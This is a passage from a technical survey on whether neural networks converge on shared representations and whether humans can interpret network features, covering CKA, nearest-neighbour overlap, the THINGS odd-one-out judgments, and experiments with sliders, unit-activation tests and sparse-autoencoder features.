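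*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) restates the hypothesis in terms of which behaviour networks are required to share. A very large set of internal organisations can produce the same outputs on ordinary data. The set is smaller if the networks must also respond in the same way when someone intervenes on the underlying causes. Fractured and entangled representations meet the first requirement but not the second. This makes the hypothesis more precise but adds no evidence about large models. It also implies that no benchmark drawn from the usual data, however large, could detect the problem.

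## Comparisons of machine representations with each other and with human judgments

Kumar and colleagues could see how their skull networks differed because they were small enough to inspect neuron by neuron. For larger systems, researchers usually make a coarser comparison by checking whether two systems treat the same things as alike. The method also works for people, who can't list the numbers in their own representations but can say which of several objects are most similar.

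### How to compare different coordinates

One network may describe a photograph with 768 numbers and another with 4,096, and the 17th number in the first does not correspond to the 17th in the second. Researchers therefore run the same n items through both networks and, for each network, make a table of the similarity between every pair of items. They usually measure similarity by the inner product of the items' representations, K(i, j) = ⟨f(xᵢ), f(xⱼ)⟩. Both tables have n rows and n columns, however long the representations are. To compare an image network with a language model, researchers use captioned pictures and make one table for the pictures and another for the captions.

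The nearest-neighbour overlap asks how often two systems agree on an item's closest companions. For each item i, it takes the k most similar items in system A and the k most similar in system B, and computes the share that the two lists have in common:

overlap = average over all i of |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

If the two lists for a photograph of a lighthouse share three of their ten items, that photograph contributes 0.3. Unrelated systems score k/(n − 1) on average, because each item on one list has that chance of being on the other. With 1,000 items and k = 10, that is about 0.01.

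Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses all pairs and the sizes of their similarities. It first subtracts the row and column averages from each table, which gives K̄_A and K̄_B. It then multiplies the two tables entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by the tables' overall sizes:

CKA = Σ K̄_A(i, j)·K̄_B(i, j) / (‖K̄_A‖·‖K̄_B‖)

Here ‖K̄‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of K̄. CKA is 1 if the centred tables are proportional.

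The two measures can disagree. Suppose a map shows three pairs of houses along a straight road, at 0 and 1, 10 and 11, and 20 and 21 kilometres. A second map swaps the positions of the last two pairs. Every house has the same nearest neighbour on both maps, so the overlap for k = 1 is perfect. But CKA is only about 0.25, because the second map changes most of the distances between the pairs.

Neither measure can detect a rotation, because rotating a representation leaves every inner product unchanged. For the discs, the representation with separate features for size and brightness therefore agrees perfectly with the mixed one on both measures. High agreement is evidence that two systems treat the same things as similar, but not that a person could interpret any individual feature in either system.

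### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data for different purposes are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things. In this analogy, pictures and captions are shadows of the same events, and a network that learns enough from either should end up with a similar representation. The idea is related to the natural abstraction hypothesis, but it concerns trained networks, so researchers can measure the convergence.

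Some of the evidence comes from earlier experiments in which researchers used a simple learned layer to join the first layers of one image network to the last layers of another. The combined network still performed well. Huh and colleagues then compared 78 image models on photographs of places. For each photograph, the models that did well on many other tasks placed similar sets of photographs nearby, while the weak models varied more.

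They used pictures and captions from Wikipedia to compare image networks with language models that had been trained separately. The better a language model predicted text, the more its nearest neighbours overlapped with those of the image networks. Similarly, representations based on which colours occur together in images, and on which colour words occur together in text, both roughly matched how people perceive similarity between colours.

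They suggest three reasons for convergence. Fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve one, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and networks tend to prefer simple solutions. They also prove convergence for an idealised world. Consider an encoder that learns to tell observations that occur close together in time from random pairs. At its best, the inner product of two observations a and b equals, up to a constant,

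log [P(a, b) / (P(a)·P(b))]

If rain and umbrellas each appear in 10% of moments and appear together in 5%, they appear together 0.05/(0.1 × 0.1) = 5 times as often as they would by chance. If every event produced exactly one picture and one word, the pictures of rain and umbrellas would occur together just as often as the words, so an image encoder and a text encoder would learn the same table of similarities.

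In reality a picture can have many captions, and some information exists in only one medium. Huh and colleagues ask how language could convey the experience of a total solar eclipse, or how an image could convey the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech." They found that longer captions increased the overlap, as one would expect if missing information had lowered it. The highest overlap between image and language models was only 0.16 out of a possible 1, which is far above chance but means that more than eight of every ten neighbours differed between the two models. Huh and colleagues left open how to interpret this score.

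### Whether the convergence survives correction

Gröger, Wen and Brbić argued in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (February 2026) that larger models can score higher on similarity even if their representations have nothing in common. One cause is width, the length of the list of numbers that represents each item. Long random lists are nearly perpendicular to each other, so each item is similar to itself and to little else, and any two tables of similarities between items look alike. With 1,000 items and 1,000 independent random numbers per item, CKA is about 0.5. Nearest-neighbour overlap doesn't have this problem, because its chance level depends only on the number of neighbours (k) and the number of items (n).

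The other cause is depth, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. A 12-layer model and a 32-layer model have 384 pairs of layers, any of which could score high by chance, and deeper models have more.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so they no longer match their pictures, then repeat the whole comparison many times, including the search for the best layers. The score that only 5% of the shuffled comparisons exceed is the threshold, which becomes zero on the corrected scale. A perfect score stays at 1. If the observed score is 0.6 and the threshold is 0.5, the corrected score is (0.6 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.2.

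Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of image and language models. The correlation between CKA and the quality of the language model fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. As the language models improved, they agreed more with the image models on which items were neighbours, but not on how far apart the items were. The researchers therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge only on local neighbourhoods, which they can still arrange differently.

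Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubted that these neighbourhoods are local. Among 1,024 pictures, even the ten nearest neighbours of a car may have little to do with it, because the collection contains nothing closer. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million, the overlap between image and language models for k = 10 fell from 0.135 to 0.008. An image network might now find another car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car. Two image networks, or two language models, still overlapped by 0.35 to 0.62 in collections this large, so fine-grained agreement was possible within one medium.

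When k was set to 1% of the collection, the overlap between media stayed stable as the collection grew. Koepke and colleagues concluded that image and language models share broad categories but organise the details differently. They also found that missing detail in the captions explained only part of the gap, because lengthening captions beyond 100 to 250 words brought little further improvement. When they extended the comparison to 55 language models, the newer ones no longer showed the predicted rise in agreement as their scores on reasoning tests improved.

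In September 2026, You, Jang and colleagues pointed out in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that the measures Gröger and colleagues had compared differ in two ways. Nearest-neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, whereas CKA is global and uses them. To separate the two differences, You and colleagues used a global measure that ignores distances. They built a minimum spanning tree for each system, which is the shortest set of links that connects all items, and counted the links that two systems share. This overlap also rose with model quality after the correction. When they also required the linked items to be about equally far apart in both systems, the overlap rose less and eventually levelled off. In their view, structure converges at both local and global scales, but geometry converges much less.

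In October, *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) challenged all three critical papers. A minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. The trees for the two maps of the road share three of their five links, and all three join the two houses of a pair. In the image and language models that Shi, Han and colleagues studied, nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the shared links. The supposedly global measure therefore mostly repeats the local one. They also attribute the collapse in the collection of 15 million at least partly to using a fixed k, which covers shorter distances as a collection grows.

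They object mainly to the correction, because the chance level of the best match over all layers rises with the effective number of dimensions, so subtracting it can remove a real trend along with a false one. For the LLaMA-1 family of language models, the correction changed the trend in CKA from 0.68 to −0.85, and they could predict this drop from the features of single models. When they instead compared fixed layers, either middle or final, the trend kept its direction after correction. So it remains open whether representations converge globally. The original hypothesis requires agreement on all distances, but the main evidence for it, nearest-neighbour overlap, is a much weaker test.

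The safest conclusion from these papers is that image and language models agree on roughly which items are similar far more than they would by chance. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, offer an explanation based on sparse features. If two models detect the same few attributes in each picture, such as "animal" and "outdoors", but give them different weights and directions, items that share many attributes will be neighbours in both models, although the distances will differ. As evidence, they trained sparse autoencoders on a variety of models and found that the sparse features often agreed across models more than the original representations did. This suggests that part of what models share is a set of attributes. But agreement between tables of similarities doesn't show which features correspond across models or provide names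 for them.

### From agreement to a single reality

Even complete agreement would not establish what the representations are about. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, explain this with a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. If dogs cause a certain internal state, and a horse seen in poor light sometimes causes it too, the state might stand for dogs, in which case the horse is an error, or for "dog, or horse in poor light". Two networks that both have this state would agree perfectly, but their agreement would not show which of these the state stands for.

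Landau and Keren think that answering this question requires studying what the rest of the system does with the state and when that leads to success or failure. The strictest sense of "representation" that Baker and colleagues distinguish similarly requires a state to influence what the system does. Without such an analysis, the evidence fits the weaker claim that large models learn similar useful structures. Part of the similarity could come from the data, since people chose what to photograph and what to write about. Landau and Keren accept that one can also read the Platonic hypothesis as a more modest claim about shared statistics, to which their objection does not apply.

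*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects instead that representations cannot converge to reality as Huh and colleagues describe it, because they describe it as a probability distribution over events, and a distribution isn't a representation. Their idealised proof does provide a possible endpoint, the table of similarities based on how often things occur together, but that endpoint is the same for all media only if every event has exactly one picture and one description.

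### Brains and behaviour

If networks converge because they model the same world, they should also come to resemble brains. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 25 studies that used brain scans to test this for language models and, in some cases, models of sound or images. In most studies, researchers trained a linear predictor to estimate brain activity from a model's representation of the same text, sound or film that participants were given. López-Cardona and colleagues conclude that the findings support the Platonic hypothesis, since larger models usually predicted brain activity better. But in one study, this advantage shrank or reversed once the researchers allowed for the larger models' greater width, the same problem that Gröger and colleagues found with CKA.

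In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) looked at which parts of an image network resemble the brain. Networks with very different designs shared a set of dimensions, and these shared dimensions best matched human brain activity. Reducing each network to fewer than ten of them had little effect on its similarity to the brain, so a high similarity score can depend on a small part of what a network represents.

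Behavioural experiments test more directly what people treat as alike. In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three pictures and picks the one least like the others. Given a lizard, a fish and a leaf, most people would presumably pick the leaf. To get a network's choice, researchers compute the inner product of its representations for each pair of pictures, take the pair with the largest value as the most similar, and count the remaining picture as the odd one out. A network that groups pictures by colour and texture might pair the lizard with the leaf and pick the fish.

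The largest collection of such judgments is part of THINGS, a database of object images. In it, 12,340 people gave 4.7 million responses to sets of three pictures, drawn from 1,854 pictures of different objects. There are about a billion possible sets, so researchers fit models to the responses to predict the rest. Random guessing would predict a third of the choices correctly, while the best possible model could predict about 67%, because people disagree with each other.

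*Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) used judgments of this kind and found that a network's size and design had essentially no effect on its agreement with people, while its training data and objective mattered much more. The networks' representations of food and animals fitted people's judgments, but those of royal and sports-related objects did not. A linear transformation learned from one set of human judgments also improved agreement on two others, so the networks already contained much of the relevant information but weighted it wrongly.

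### Retraining vision models on human judgments

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, used this finding to retrain image models in three steps:

1. They took a large image model and learned a linear transformation of its representation, plus a constant shift, that predicted the THINGS responses and how uncertain people were about them. This "teacher" matched 61.7% of the choices on new sets of three.
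2. The teacher sorted the photographs in ImageNet into 500 clusters. The researchers drew ten million sets of three, typically two pictures from one cluster and one from another, and recorded how likely the teacher was to pick each as the odd one out.
3. They trained other image models to reproduce these probabilities.

To test the result, they collected new human judgments at three levels. At the coarse level, the three pictures came from very different categories; at the fine level, all three came from the same category; and at the boundary level, two belonged together and one did not. The table gives the share of sets for which a model made the same choice as most people. The last column shows how well people agreed with each other.

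| Level | Models before retraining | Models after retraining | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Fine | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Boundary | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

The gains were largest at the coarse level, where the weakest model had done little better than guessing. Models can score higher than people because the target is the majority's choice, which a single person often doesn't share. Before retraining, the models' uncertainty at the coarse level had little relation to how long people took to answer, but afterwards the correlation was about 0.5.

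The retraining changed which pictures were close together. In one of the original models, lizards were near some plants and fruits because of similar colours, textures or backgrounds, and afterwards they were near other animals. The retraining also helped with other tasks. When a linear probe learned new classes from one example each, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. All the models also did better on photographs that machines tend to misclassify, by up to 9.5 percentage points, and on test images from different subgroups than the training images, such as other breeds of the same animal.

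So representations that fit human similarity judgments better can also be better for prediction. But people supplied the missing structure in this experiment, so it is not evidence that networks find that structure on their own. The loss depends only on similarities within each set of three, which stay the same when the representation is rotated. The retraining therefore does not favor readable features, although later experiments found that coarse agreement with human similarity predicts such features. Muttenthaler and colleagues add that judgments may differ between individuals and cultures, and that copying human judgment includes copying its flaws.

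They also mention that their models ignore context. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) addresses this limitation. One of its examples uses pictures of a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. A model with fixed similarities groups the two vehicles and leaves out the dog. People who were given a picture of a deer as context left out the canoe, because the other two pictures contain animals.

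To model this, Born and colleagues replace the inner product xᵢᵀxⱼ with xᵢᵀA_c xⱼ, where a small network computes the matrix A_c from the context picture. The matrix gives more weight to some directions, here those that distinguish animals. This improved predictions of people's choices by up to 15% over a model without context, and it also helped models already retrained on human judgments. A single fixed table of similarities therefore can't fully describe what people treat as alike. Born and colleagues also note that their model can reweight any direction, whereas people can shift their attention only between certain predetermined ones. Rotating a representation therefore matters for a person, although it doesn't for a linear predictor.

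Most of these tests use only pictures. *Aligned Machine* (2026) is a benchmark for models that represent both pictures and text. In it, people judge which of two pairs is more alike.

### Categories and typical members

Language models agree with people about broad categories too, but much less about which members of a category are most typical. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, for example. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) digitised three classic psychological studies from the 1970s, with typicality ratings for 1,049 items in 34 categories. They compared these data with the representations of the same words in more than 40 language models.

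They first grouped the words by their representations and compared the groups with the human categories. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models averaged about 0.45 at their input layer and 0.55 at their best layer. Model size made little difference. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60 and matched or beat models a hundred times larger. Agreement on typicality was much weaker, with correlations below 0.2 for most models.

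Shani and colleagues explain the difference as a trade-off between compression and meaning. They score a way of grouping items by adding two costs:

cost = I(X; C) + β · (average squared distance of items from the centre of their group)

The first term is the amount of information, in bits, that an item's group gives about which item it is. For eight items, it is 0 bits if they are all in one group, 1 bit if they are in two groups of four, and 3 bits if each is in its own group. Using fewer groups lowers this term but usually raises the second, because less similar items are grouped together. β sets the weight of the second term.

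The groups derived from language models had lower costs than the human categories. Shani and colleagues conclude that the models compress aggressively, while people keep "inefficient" concepts whose details help them reason flexibly. The result fits that interpretation but doesn't establish it. The second term of the cost measures distances between representations, and the method that formed the models' groups looks for groups with small distances. People's categories developed for other purposes, so their higher cost is not surprising. The experiment also didn't test whether the extra detail helps people reason.

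### The dimensions behind the choices

Two systems can make the same odd-one-out choice for different reasons. A person may group a strawberry with a cherry because both are fruit, and a network may do so because both are red. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) tried to identify such reasons in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*. They used the human responses from THINGS and generated 20 million choices from VGG-16, an older image classifier. For each set of choices, they learned to describe every object with a short list of numbers that predicted the choices. None of the numbers could be negative, and most had to be zero. The preference for zeros singles out particular dimensions, which the similarity tables do not.

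The method found 68 dimensions for people and 70 for the network. Two experts, who didn't know which were which, judged whether each dimension was mainly about meaning (such as "food"), mainly about appearance (such as "round" or "green"), or a mixture. Most of the human dimensions were about meaning, while many more of the network's were visual or mixed. Four other networks showed the same visual bias. The bias was weaker, but still present, in CLIP, which learns from captions.

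The overall similarity tables for people and the network had a correlation of 0.55. For single dimensions, the best matches reached 0.80, and the rest declined gradually. Mahner and colleagues also removed one dimension at a time to see which ones mattered for each choice. In a sizable fraction of cases, people and the network chose the same picture based on very different dimensions.

Common tools for interpreting networks did not reveal these differences. Twelve people named the network's dimensions after seeing pictures with high and lower values. The researchers then highlighted the parts of a picture that a dimension responded to, generated new pictures that maximised it, and changed colours, shapes and backgrounds. The results largely fitted the names, but a direct comparison with the matching human dimensions showed that the names were only approximate. For example, the human dimension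 for animals was high for animals generally, while its closest match in the network was very low for some animals and high for cages and wire mesh.

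## Experiments on whether people can tell what a feature stands for

In the study by Mahner and colleagues, people gave the dimensions only approximate names, so asking for a name is a weak test of whether people understand a feature. Tasks with a right answer give better evidence, because people should find the answer more easily if they know what the feature responds to, although they can often find it in other ways too. Such tasks go back to at least 2009.

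### Spotting the intruding word

*Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) tested topic models, then a popular tool for exploring large collections of text. A topic model learns a set of topics, each of which gives every word a probability, and describes each document as a mixture of them. In a newspaper archive, one topic might give high probabilities to "film", "theater" and "director". Each topic is a feature, and the list of topic proportions is the document's representation. Researchers usually judged these models by how well they predicted the words of new documents, and assumed that the topics made sense to people.

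To check this assumption, Chang and colleagues took the five most probable words of a topic, added a word that was improbable in that topic but probable in another, and shuffled the six. They asked people to pick the word that didn't belong. Among dog, cat, horse, apple, pig and cow, most people quickly pick "apple". If a topic has no theme, people can only guess, and they find the added word about one time in six. A topic's score is the share of people who find the added word. In one topic of mostly political words, seven out of eight people picked "taxis", which was one of the topic's own words.

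In a second task, people read a document's title and first few sentences and saw four topics. The model had assigned a large share of the document to three of them, and people had to pick the fourth.

Chang and colleagues compared three kinds of topic model on about 8,400 articles from the *New York Times* and 10,000 from Wikipedia, with 50, 100 or 150 topics. The correlated topic model, which learns which topics tend to occur together, usually predicted new text best. With 150 topics on Wikipedia, it gave the words that occurred in a new document an average rank of 852 out of a vocabulary of 15,273, compared with 930 for latent Dirichlet allocation, a simpler model. But people were worst at spotting intruders, words added to a topic that didn't belong there, in the correlated model's topics, and usually best with the simpler model.

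Part of this difference may come from the task. The intruder is a typical word from another topic, and in a model with correlated topics, that topic may be closely related to the one being tested. A word about football is hard to spot among words about athletics, even if both topics make sense. Chang and colleagues mention this possibility.

### Rebuilding a picture with sliders

Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, designed a test for models that produce a picture or a curve from a short list of numbers. The person sees the model's current picture and a target picture. Each number has a slider, and moving it changes the current picture immediately. The person tries to make the two pictures agree by at least 90%, and may move on after 30 seconds without success. Someone who knows that the second slider controls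 size can set it directly instead of experimenting.

The experiment used two kinds of data with known factors: dSprites, the collection of simple shapes from the 12,000-model study, and curves made by adding a wave to a straight line. For each kind, 15 people worked with three models: an ordinary autoencoder, whose features were heavily entangled; a variational autoencoder, whose features were partly disentangled; and a model whose sliders were the true factors. The error in the table is the difference between the two pictures, added up over the time a person spent on the task.

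| Data | Model | Targets reached | Difficulty, from 1 to 7 | Error, in thousands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | Autoencoder | 15% | 6.9 | 55.8 |
| Shapes | Variational autoencoder | 51% | 6.2 | 60.1 |
| Shapes | True factors | 75% | 4.2 | 23.6 |
| Curves | Autoencoder | 34% | 5.9 | 163.5 |
| Curves | Variational autoencoder | 63% | 4.1 | 59.6 |
| Curves | True factors | 83% | 4.0 | 52.0 |

People reached more targets with models that had higher disentanglement scores. One person who tried the variational autoencoder for shapes noticed that two sliders both moved the object diagonally, much like the mixed features u and v in the disc example, and found this confusing enough to need trial and error. People evidently struggle with such mixtures, even though they don't hinder a linear predictor. The comparison was easy, though, because the true factors were things like size and position,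 which everyone has words for.

Ross and colleagues also tested models of handwritten digits, for which nobody knows the true factors. With five features, people reached 38% of the targets using the autoencoder, 62% using the β-TCVAE (a variational autoencoder that encourages independent features), and 73% using a β-TCVAE that was also trained on digit labels. The version trained on labels had the lowest error, at 6.3 thousand, but the plain β-TCVAE did no better than the autoencoder (16.0 thousand against 15.7 thousand), partly because a few people made very large errors.

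In a smaller study, ten students thought aloud while they moved the sliders and could write a label next to each one. Only about 20% labelled any of the autoencoder's features, but all of them labelled at least one feature in each of the other two models. For the feature trained on digit labels, they wrote "number", "digit" and "class". For another feature of the same model, the labels ranged from "up" to "paint white". One student knew what certain sliders did but said "there's not an agreed upon word for it", so people can sometimes predict a feature's effect without having a name for it.

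People can also reach a target without understanding the features, by moving one slider at a time and watching whether the agreement goes up. One student said this took so little thought that you could hold a conversation while doing it. Some of the successes therefore came from blind search. In the online study of digits, Ross and colleagues also excluded people who reached no target. They kept 88% of the people who used the ten-feature label-trained model but only 42% of those who used the ten-feature autoencoder, so the autoencoder's results probably look better than they should.

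A simpler task gave misleading results. People saw a picture and example pictures for one hidden number, and guessed whether the number was low, medium or high. In one version of this task, they were right 81% of the time with the entangled autoencoder for curves, but only 65% with the true factors. They mostly matched pictures by eye without working out what the number meant. Some true factors were also hard to judge this way. For example, a shape rotated by almost a full turn looks nearly the same as an unrotated one, although the first counts as high and the second as low.

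The slider test works for five or ten features, but Ross and colleagues doubt that people could handle a hundred unless only a few mattered at a time. The test also requires a model that can turn its numbers back into pictures, which most encoders can't do.

### Choosing the image that activates a unit

Another kind of test examines one feature at a time and works for almost any image network. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) showed people nine images that strongly activate a unit, such as a single neuron, and nine that barely activate it. People then chose which of two new images they thought would activate the unit more, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

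The researchers tested 767 units from nine networks and collected more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed their quality checks. They had some reason to expect larger networks to be easier to read, because a network with more neurons has less need for superposition. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, then almost ten years old, with 6.8 million parameters, to one with 89 million. Some had learned from about a million photographs and others from 400 million.

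People were right about 80% of the time for all nine networks, and none of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. The networks' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to 85%, but it was unrelated to how well people did when the examples were real photographs. Synthetic images generated to activate a unit as strongly as possible helped people less than photographs did.

The 80% also came from the easiest version of the task, where the two new images were the most and least activating ones in the whole collection. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two networks with slightly less extreme new images, around the 99th percentile of activation. People did much worse, and with synthetic examples their accuracy was close to chance. So people could recognise what activates a unit most strongly but had only a limited idea of how it responds to other images. If a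 feature is interpretable only when people can predict where it will be active, most of these units are only partly interpretable.

Experiments of this size are expensive, so Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, tried to replace the people with a program. The program uses a measure of visual similarity to pick whichever new image looks more like the unit's most activating images. They compared its choices with people's on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Its highest score was 0.71, and it did this well only for the early layers of the network.

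They then looked for readable directions in an early layer using a related measure, the similarity among the images that most activate a feature. Directions found by clustering scored higher than single neurons, as expected if the network stores features in superposition. But the evidence depends on a program that imitates people only moderately well.

### Why people can pass without understanding the feature

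In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) found a flaw in the two-image test. If the images that barely activate a unit all show corn, a person can rule out a new picture of corn without knowing what the unit responds to.

To see how much this matters, the researchers replaced the nine strongly activating images with ones ranked around 25,000th out of 50,000 by activation. These images give almost no information about the unit, so people who relied on understanding it should have been right 50% of the time. They were right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 (2,480 trials) and 53.6% for ViT-B/32 (1,840 trials). Both results are too far above 50% to be luck.

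Networks are hard to compare because their baselines differ. In the earlier study, people scored 83% with ResNet-50 and 80% with ViT-B/32. Colin and colleagues subtract each network's baseline, which leaves 23 points for ResNet-50 and 26.4 for ViT-B/32, and conclude that the ranking reverses. But the reversal depends on the method of correction. People gained 23 of the 40 points available above the baseline with ResNet-50 and 26.4 of 46.4 with ViT-B/32, or about 57% in both cases. The safer conclusion is that the test doesn't show which of the two is easier to read.

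### Pointing at features and describing them

Colin and colleagues designed two tasks that people can't answer by ruling out a wrong option. In one, people point to where a feature is active in a new image. In the other, they describe the feature in their own words.

Researchers tested six vision transformers, a common type of image network. ViT-S and ViT-B had learned from labelled photographs. The other four were foundation models. DINOv2 and DINOv3 had learned from images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP from images with captions. ViT-S was a small network, and the other five were one size larger.

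The researchers tested features from sparse autoencoders rather than single neurons. They trained an autoencoder on the last layer of each network, which produced a dictionary of several thousand features. To choose comparable features from each network, they took one image from each of 559 broad categories and selected the three features that mattered most to a linear probe's prediction for that image. This gave 1,677 trials per network and almost 6,000 different features in all.

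For each feature, participants saw a synthetic image that activates it, nine photographs that activate it strongly, and heatmaps showing where it is active in those photographs. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from the 377 participants who passed the quality checks.

In the pointing task, people clicked on a new photograph, and the researchers looked up the value of that photograph's heatmap at the clicked spot. They converted this value to a percentile p, the share of the heatmap with values no higher than the one at the click. They then stretched the scale so that the heatmap's average value, which sits at percentile p_μ, always scores 0.5:

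- For a click below the average, the score is 0.5·p/p_μ.
- For a click at or above the average, it is 0.5 + 0.5·(p − p_μ)/(1 − p_μ).

Suppose a feature is active only in one corner, so that 70% of the image is below the average and p_μ = 0.7. A click at the 91st percentile scores 0.5 + 0.5·0.21/0.3 = 0.85, and a click at the 35th scores 0.25. The researchers treat 0.5 as chance, but random clicks would average 0.4 in this example, so the scale scores features that are active in a small area slightly too low.

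In the description task, people wrote a short description of a feature and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. To measure fit, the researchers used CLIP to compare each description with small crops from the nine photographs, taken around the spot where the feature was most active. Fit scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.35, and mismatched descriptions and crops scored 0.19 on average. The researchers also measured agreement, which is how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were. The table gives the pointing scores as percentages. The last column gives scores for the same clicks, using heatmaps from a second method.

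| Network | Learned from | Pointing | Fit | Agreement | Confidence | Pointing, second heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 | 69.2 |
| ViT-B | Labels | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 | 73.8 |
| DINOv2 | Images | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 | 64.9 |
| DINOv3 | Images | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 | 72.4 |
| CLIP | Captions | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 | 72.2 |
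| SigLIP | Captions | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 | 57.8 |

ViT-B scored higher than all four foundation models of the same size on pointing, fit and agreement. Colin and colleagues suggest that foundation models may have developed "superhuman" features, which work well for the task but make little sense to people.

The result is clear for DINOv2 and SigLIP but less so for DINOv3 and CLIP. With the second heatmap method, ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 shrinks from 6.4 points to 1.4, and ViT-S falls below both DINOv3 and CLIP. The choice of features may also favour the networks trained on labels. The researchers tested the features that mattered most for predicting ImageNet's categories, and training on labels pushes a network towards categories that people named. DINOv2 may have more readable features that matter for other tasks.

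Sparse autoencoders don't always learn the same features when retrained, so Colin and colleagues trained a second one for each network with a different random seed. Between 50% and 84% of the features had a match in the second autoencoder. Counting only those features changed the pointing scores by at most 3.3 points, and both supervised networks still scored highest.

### What goes with readability

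None of the three scores correlated significantly with the networks' performance at classifying images, marking out objects, or telling which patches belong to the same object. The researchers conclude that capability and readability are largely independent, so nobody should expect better performance to make features more readable.

However, these correlations all rest on six networks, so a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 in either direction to be statistically significant. The correlation between fit and performance at marking out objects was −0.77, which is consistent with no relation, but equally with a real trade-off in which better networks have less readable features. The data do make it unlikely that readability rises steeply with capability, which agrees with what Zimmermann and colleagues found in nine other networks.

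Two properties did go with readability. One was how focal the features were, meaning how far their activity was confined to a small part of the image. The researchers measured this from the n values x of each heatmap:

H = (√n − ‖x‖₁/‖x‖₂) / (√n − 1)

Here ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the values and ‖x‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. With four pixels, H is 0 if all four are equally active, 0.59 if two are, and 1 if only one is. A network's average H correlated with its pointing score (ρ = 0.91), fit (ρ = 0.99) and agreement (ρ = 0.82). This is plausible because people can more easily identify a feature that is active only on wheels than one that is active across half the scene.

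Some of this relation may come from how the researchers measured it. They used heatmaps from the same method to calculate H and to score the clicks. They also used these heatmaps to choose the crops for the fit score, and a small crop captures a focal feature better than a diffuse one. The agreement score avoids this problem because it compares only people's words, and its correlation was the weakest of the three. Zimmermann and colleagues had looked for a similar relation among single units and found no reliable one. However, differences between six networks need not match differences between units, and single neurons aren't the same as features from a sparse autoencoder.

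The other property was agreement with people about which things are broadly alike. When the researchers measured it with the THINGS judgments, its correlation was 0.84 with pointing and 0.85 with fit and agreement. With the coarse judgments that Muttenthaler and colleagues collected, the correlations were only 0.6 to 0.71 and not significant. Agreement on fine distinctions, such as which of two butterflies looks more like a third, had no clear relation with readability. It also didn't matter whether a network relied on the same parts of an image as people do.

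These results fit the idea that networks become more readable when they organise the world into the categories people use. But six networks are too few to separate the two properties, which may just occur together. A proper test would involve training otherwise identical networks with and without encouragement towards focal features or human similarity judgments, then repeating the pointing and describing tasks. DINOv3 gives some reason for optimism, because its training explicitly encourages local features and it scored about nine points higher than DINOv2 on pointing while remaining one of the most capable networks in the study.

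### Confidence is a poor guide

People were most confident about DINOv2, with an average rating of 3.68, but it ranked last on pointing and agreement and second to last on fit. Across the six networks, confidence correlated at only 0.34 with fit and 0.30 with agreement. Average confidence ranged only from 3.38 to 3.68, so people hardly seemed to notice that some networks were harder to read than others.

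A researcher who names a feature from its top images alone can get the name wrong. Nine photographs of dogs can easily suggest the name "dog" even if the feature responds to the grass in them, and the researcher cannot notice the mistake without a further test. Colin and colleagues point out that others have treated DINOv2 as a model of interpretable representations.

### Automated scoring for language models

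Sparse autoencoders for language models can have millions of features, far too many for people to read. Researchers therefore usually let another language model do it, with a method that Steven Bills and colleagues proposed for single neurons in 2023:

1. Collect passages of text in which the feature is active.
2. Ask a language model to describe in words what these passages have in common.
3. Give the description to a language model, along with new passages, and ask it to predict how active the feature will be in each.
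4. Compare the predictions with the real activity. In the original version, the score is the correlation between them.

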